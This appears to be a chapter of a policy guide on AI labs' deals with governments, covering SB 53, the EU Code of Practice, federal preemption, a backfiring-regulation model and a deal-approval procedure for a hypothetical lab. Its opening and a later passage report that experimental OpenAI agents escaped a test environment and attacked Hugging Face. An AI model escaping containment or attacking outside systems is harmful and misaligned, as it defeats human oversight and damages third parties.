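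The harder test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for about two and a half days. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

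The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, which had expressly left both sides free to litigate other matters. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has decided who is right. Although the agreement had promised the attorney general "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, he still needed subpoenas when something went badly wrong.

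### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union started with a law and then let companies choose how to show that they comply. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must persuade the European Commission that their own methods are good enough.

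Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act, which is the EU approach's main advantage over the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House collected in 2023. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

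CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any of the American state laws it compared. The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of these models only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use that power.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, limitations and risk assessment results. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks. According to Brookings, they must report a critical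 safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

The law therefore makes a company's voluntary framework enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large lab. In the earlier example, where a two-week delay cost Alder $50 million, $1 million is the cost of about seven hours of delay.

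*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025), published by an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and later removed them. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects when they report a danger.

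Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53, arguing that disclosure and incident reports let the state build rules around demonstrated risks without committing to technical requirements too early. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), similarly describes SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy.

This defence depends on the state learning about the incidents that matter, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law a month after the attack,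 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company's requests included independent audits.

| | OpenAI's 2025 agreements | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | Two attorneys general, through the courts | The European Commission, under the AI Act | California's attorney general |
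| What does the company get? | No objection to its restructuring | An easier way to show compliance | Nothing in exchange |
| Does it bind rivals? | No | The Act does, even if they don't sign | Yes, if they are large enough |
| Can the company change the terms alone? | No, but the nonprofit can give up control after notice | It can leave the code but not the Act | It can rewrite its framework if it publishes the reasons |

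A lab that wants its precautions to become general rules should prefer the options in the second or third column. A one-company agreement is still useful when a regulator already has power over that company and no law exists yet.

### Using a law as a reason to refuse

Suppose an official offers Alder a contract if it will quietly skip its usual test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. If SB 53 applies and Alder's published framework requires the test, skipping it would be illegal, so not even the chief executive could lawfully agree to it.

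Alder could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, so Alder couldn't invent a technical reason. Few officials would want Alder to publish that it dropped a test for biological weapons at their request. The law therefore gives Alder the kind of credible refusal that Kaufmann and Wei thought would protect businesses from bribery.

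SB 53 gives Alder less protection against an official who doesn't mind the publicity, because it mostly lets each company choose its own thresholds. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, which may be where a lab needs it most. Before relying on the law in talks with the Pentagon, a lab should ask its lawyers how broad that exception is.

A law that enforces whatever a company has written also encourages labs to keep their safety frameworks vague, because each specific promise is one they could break. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum tests for all labs. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on the most powerful models, and CSIS reports that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation. A lab covered by such a law can tell any official that it has no right to drop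 the evaluation as part of a deal.

### A federal standard in exchange for state laws

The largest trade now on offer is federal preemption, which would give the industry one national standard in place of state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

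Congress has not passed one. The three state laws remained on the books in the autumn of 2026, and in November Ziosi was still advising California on carrying out SB 53.

The best argument for the trade is that a federal law would bind every American lab and spare companies from meeting different rules in each state. New York, for example, requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows fifteen days. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, so the total burden could become serious. But CSIS found that state laws on safety frameworks already agree on most of what developers must do. A company can also meet several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. The burden of the safety laws alone is therefore a weak reason to cancel them.

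The trade is also risky because a bill could cancel state laws the day it is signed, while a federal standard needs an agency to write the details, hire staff and bring cases. A later administration could keep the standard in law but stop enforcing it. States could no longer step in, and labs would lose the legal duty that helped them refuse. The present administration has kept its own review framework unpublished, which is a reason to expect trouble.

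A lab that supports a federal standard should therefore ask for these terms:

- The federal duties should be at least as strong as the strongest state law they replace. If Congress copied SB 53 and cancelled the Illinois law, the country would lose compulsory outside evaluation.
- State laws should end only when the federal duties start, and only on subjects that the federal law covers.
- State attorneys general should be able to enforce the federal standard, as they already can with the federal law on children's online privacy.
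- No official should be able to exempt one company in private.

If a bill cancels state laws and offers only a promise of later standards, a lab that cares about safety should oppose it, even though the bill would save the lab money. Congress could remove duplicate paperwork without cancelling state laws, because SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

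### The "AI Grand Bargain"

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, proposes a different exchange between the government and the whole industry. It doesn't discuss cancelling state laws. Buchanan and Collins both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic.

Under the proposed bargain, the government would make it easier to build power plants and transmission lines, admit more foreign scientists, and help labs protect their models from foreign spies. The proposal cites Anthropic's estimate that AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. In return, labs would help defence and intelligence agencies adopt AI and deepen their voluntary work with CAISI on safety testing. The proposal also calls for strict guardrails against domestic surveillance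 and human rights abuses, which it describes as essential for earning developers' trust.

Much of this could be written as general rules. If Congress speeds up permits for every data centre that pays for its own power, officials can't easily use permits to extract concessions from one lab. Help against spies is harder to turn into a general rule, because an agency decides case by case whom to warn and how much to share. A lab should be careful about depending on help that an official could withdraw in a dispute.

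Buchanan and Collins's essay treats guardrails as something both sides would want. That is its weakest point, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested it a few months after the essay came out. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and punished Anthropic for keeping two guardrails. Buchanan and Collins admit that grand bargains often work better as slogans than as policy, and they expect "constant renegotiation and rebalancing". Renegotiation favours whichever side has less to lose by walking away, so the guardrails should be in a statute before the labs become deeply involved in defence work.

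### When weak rules reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak standard can be worse than none.

In the model, a general developer trains an AI system and decides how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, then invests further in it and sells the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer and more capable product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's system, the finished product, or both.

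In the simplest version, the companies split the revenue equally, and the cost of an investment is its square. Safety and performance don't affect each other's cost, so safety can be looked at alone. If the developer brings safety to x and the specialist raises it to y, their gains from safety are:

Developer: y/2 − x²

Specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

| Minimum safety | Developer's system | Finished product | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
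|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 for the developer and 0.60 for the product | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety to save the cost, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the product has the same effect.

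A minimum for the developer alone never has this effect in the model. Minimums for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each would have willingly invested more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule gives both companies that assurance.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire whenever costs take this quadratic form and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. They assume penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and their proofs cover one developer and one specialist without competitors. They also assume the specialist can make up for any safety the developer leaves out, which is doubtful for the worst dangers, since a hospital software company can't easily remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

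The model is about rules, but a weak bargain could backfire in the same way. Suppose officials persuade a defence contractor to filter the output of Alder's AI. Alder might then spend less on its own filters, and the result could be worse than if the officials had asked for nothing. This would happen only if Alder believed the contractor would keep its promise. A vague, unenforceable bargain wouldn't give Alder that confidence, so it would be less likely to do harm this way, but also less likely to do any good.

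Bargains with labs, such as testing agreements, avoid the problem because they put the duty on the general developer. But legislators may then decide that they no longer need to act, a danger the model does not cover. When officials propose a duty for a lab's customers, the lab should offer to accept a matching one.

### A procedure for approving and recording deals

Public rules will take years, and labs will keep making private deals in the meantime. A lab needs a procedure that stops a tired negotiator from giving away something important at the end of a long call. The procedure below is for Alder, and another lab could choose different sums and deadlines.

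| Concession | Who may offer it | Who approves it | When Alder publishes it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of up to $5 million | Head of government sales | Finance chief | Within 30 days | After a year at most |
| Larger payment or discount | Chief executive | Board | Within 30 days | After a year at most |
| Early access for safety testing | Head of safety | Head of safety and head of security | At signing, without security details | When the review of that model ends |
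| Dropping a limit on use that protects only Alder | Chief executive | Board, after the head of safety confirms that nobody else is at risk | Before the change takes effect | With the contract |
| Dropping a limit that protects outsiders, or lowering a safety threshold | Nobody | Nobody, as part of a deal | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Alder can still revise its thresholds, but should do so through the framework's own process. It should freeze the framework during talks, except for changes that make it stricter, and wait 60 days after the talks end before loosening anything. Otherwise nobody could tell a technical correction from a concession.

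Somebody who doesn't negotiate, such as the company secretary, should keep the record. They should log each request from an official on the same day, even if Alder refuses it, because refused requests also show how often officials return, which Alder needs to know for its estimate of repeat demands. The entry should state who asked, what they wanted, which legal power they relied on, what risk they mentioned, what they offered and what Alder answered. The board should see the record every month, and an outside auditor every year.

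California's memorandum with OpenAI is a useful model for the final text. Alder should copy its clauses on signatures, disputes and notice, and above all its statement that no oral understandings exist. The memorandum has no end date, but Alder should set one for any discount or favour, so that both sides have to justify renewing it. A safety duty should continue after the favour ends, until Alder publishes evidence that it is no longer necessary.

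Some agreements will be classified. For these, Alder can publicly disclose that an agreement exists and give the text to a director and an auditor with the right clearances. If officials ask Alder to keep even the existence of an unclassified deal secret, it should refuse.

The procedure also has to work in an emergency, since Anthropic had only ninety minutes to obey the export order of June 2026. Alder should let any two of five named directors approve a temporary step that makes a model safer or less available, but nobody should be able to loosen a safeguard under such time pressure.

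### Signs that a deal is going wrong

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but Alder should stop and find out before it continues:

- An official will state a term only on the phone. Alder should send an email setting out what it understood and record any reply.
- The request has nothing to do with the risk that officials say they are worried about. Alder should ask which legal power covers it.
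- Safety staff first hear of a concession after somebody has offered it. The offer should lapse until they have assessed it.
- Somebody edits the framework during the talks, even if the change looks like tidying up.
- The person negotiating for the government holds no government job, as with the law firms' deals in 2025.
- The deadline gets shorter but nobody can name an event that explains it.
- Officials describe Alder's duties precisely and their own as "support" or "goodwill".
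- A negotiator asks Alder not to tell its board, its auditor or another agency. Alder should end the talks and tell all three.

### One deal from request to expiry

Suppose a government department wants to use Alder's model on its secure network. The normal price is $20 million a year, and the security review usually takes nine months. On a Monday, an official calls Alder's head of government sales and offers to finish the review in three months. By Friday, he wants Alder to halve its price for the first year, provide early access to its next model, remove the biological weapons test from its framework, and publish a letter in support of canceling state AI laws.

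The company secretary records all four requests that afternoon and emails the list to the official. When he calls back to say that the biological test "was only an idea", she records that too.

On Tuesday the head of safety reads the entry and discovers that a policy manager, to save time, has already drafted a framework without the test. The freeze stops the draft from advancing. She finds no technical reason to remove the test, but she invites the department's scientists to send her examples of legitimate work that Alder's safeguards have blocked. Her team will consider them at the next regular revision.

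The finance chief works out that Alder would gain nothing by offering half price. Over the first fifteen months, it would earn $10 million from either six months of service at full price or twelve months at half price, and the twelve months would cost more to provide. With a 25% discount, it would earn $15 million from the twelve months. That discount is worth $5 million, so he can approve it without going to the board.

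Alder replies on Thursday. It offers early access for testing and asks for nothing in return, because it would give that access anyway. It refuses to remove the test, noting that California law requires it to follow its published framework. It also refuses to write the letter, which has nothing to do with the network's security. It offers the quarter off, but only if the department finishes the review within four months and applies its usual security standard.

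The official is annoyed and lets Friday pass. Alder can wait, because its fallback is the ordinary nine-month review. The department accepts the following week. The head of the review office signs the agreement, which contains no promise about future favours. Alder publishes it 20 days later, so Birch can ask for the same terms.

Eight months into the discount, a new official asks Alder to extend it for a second year and offer it to another department. Alder records this as a repeat demand in a new entry and raises its estimate of how often one concession leads to another. It declines to extend the discount, which ends four months later on the date in the agreement.
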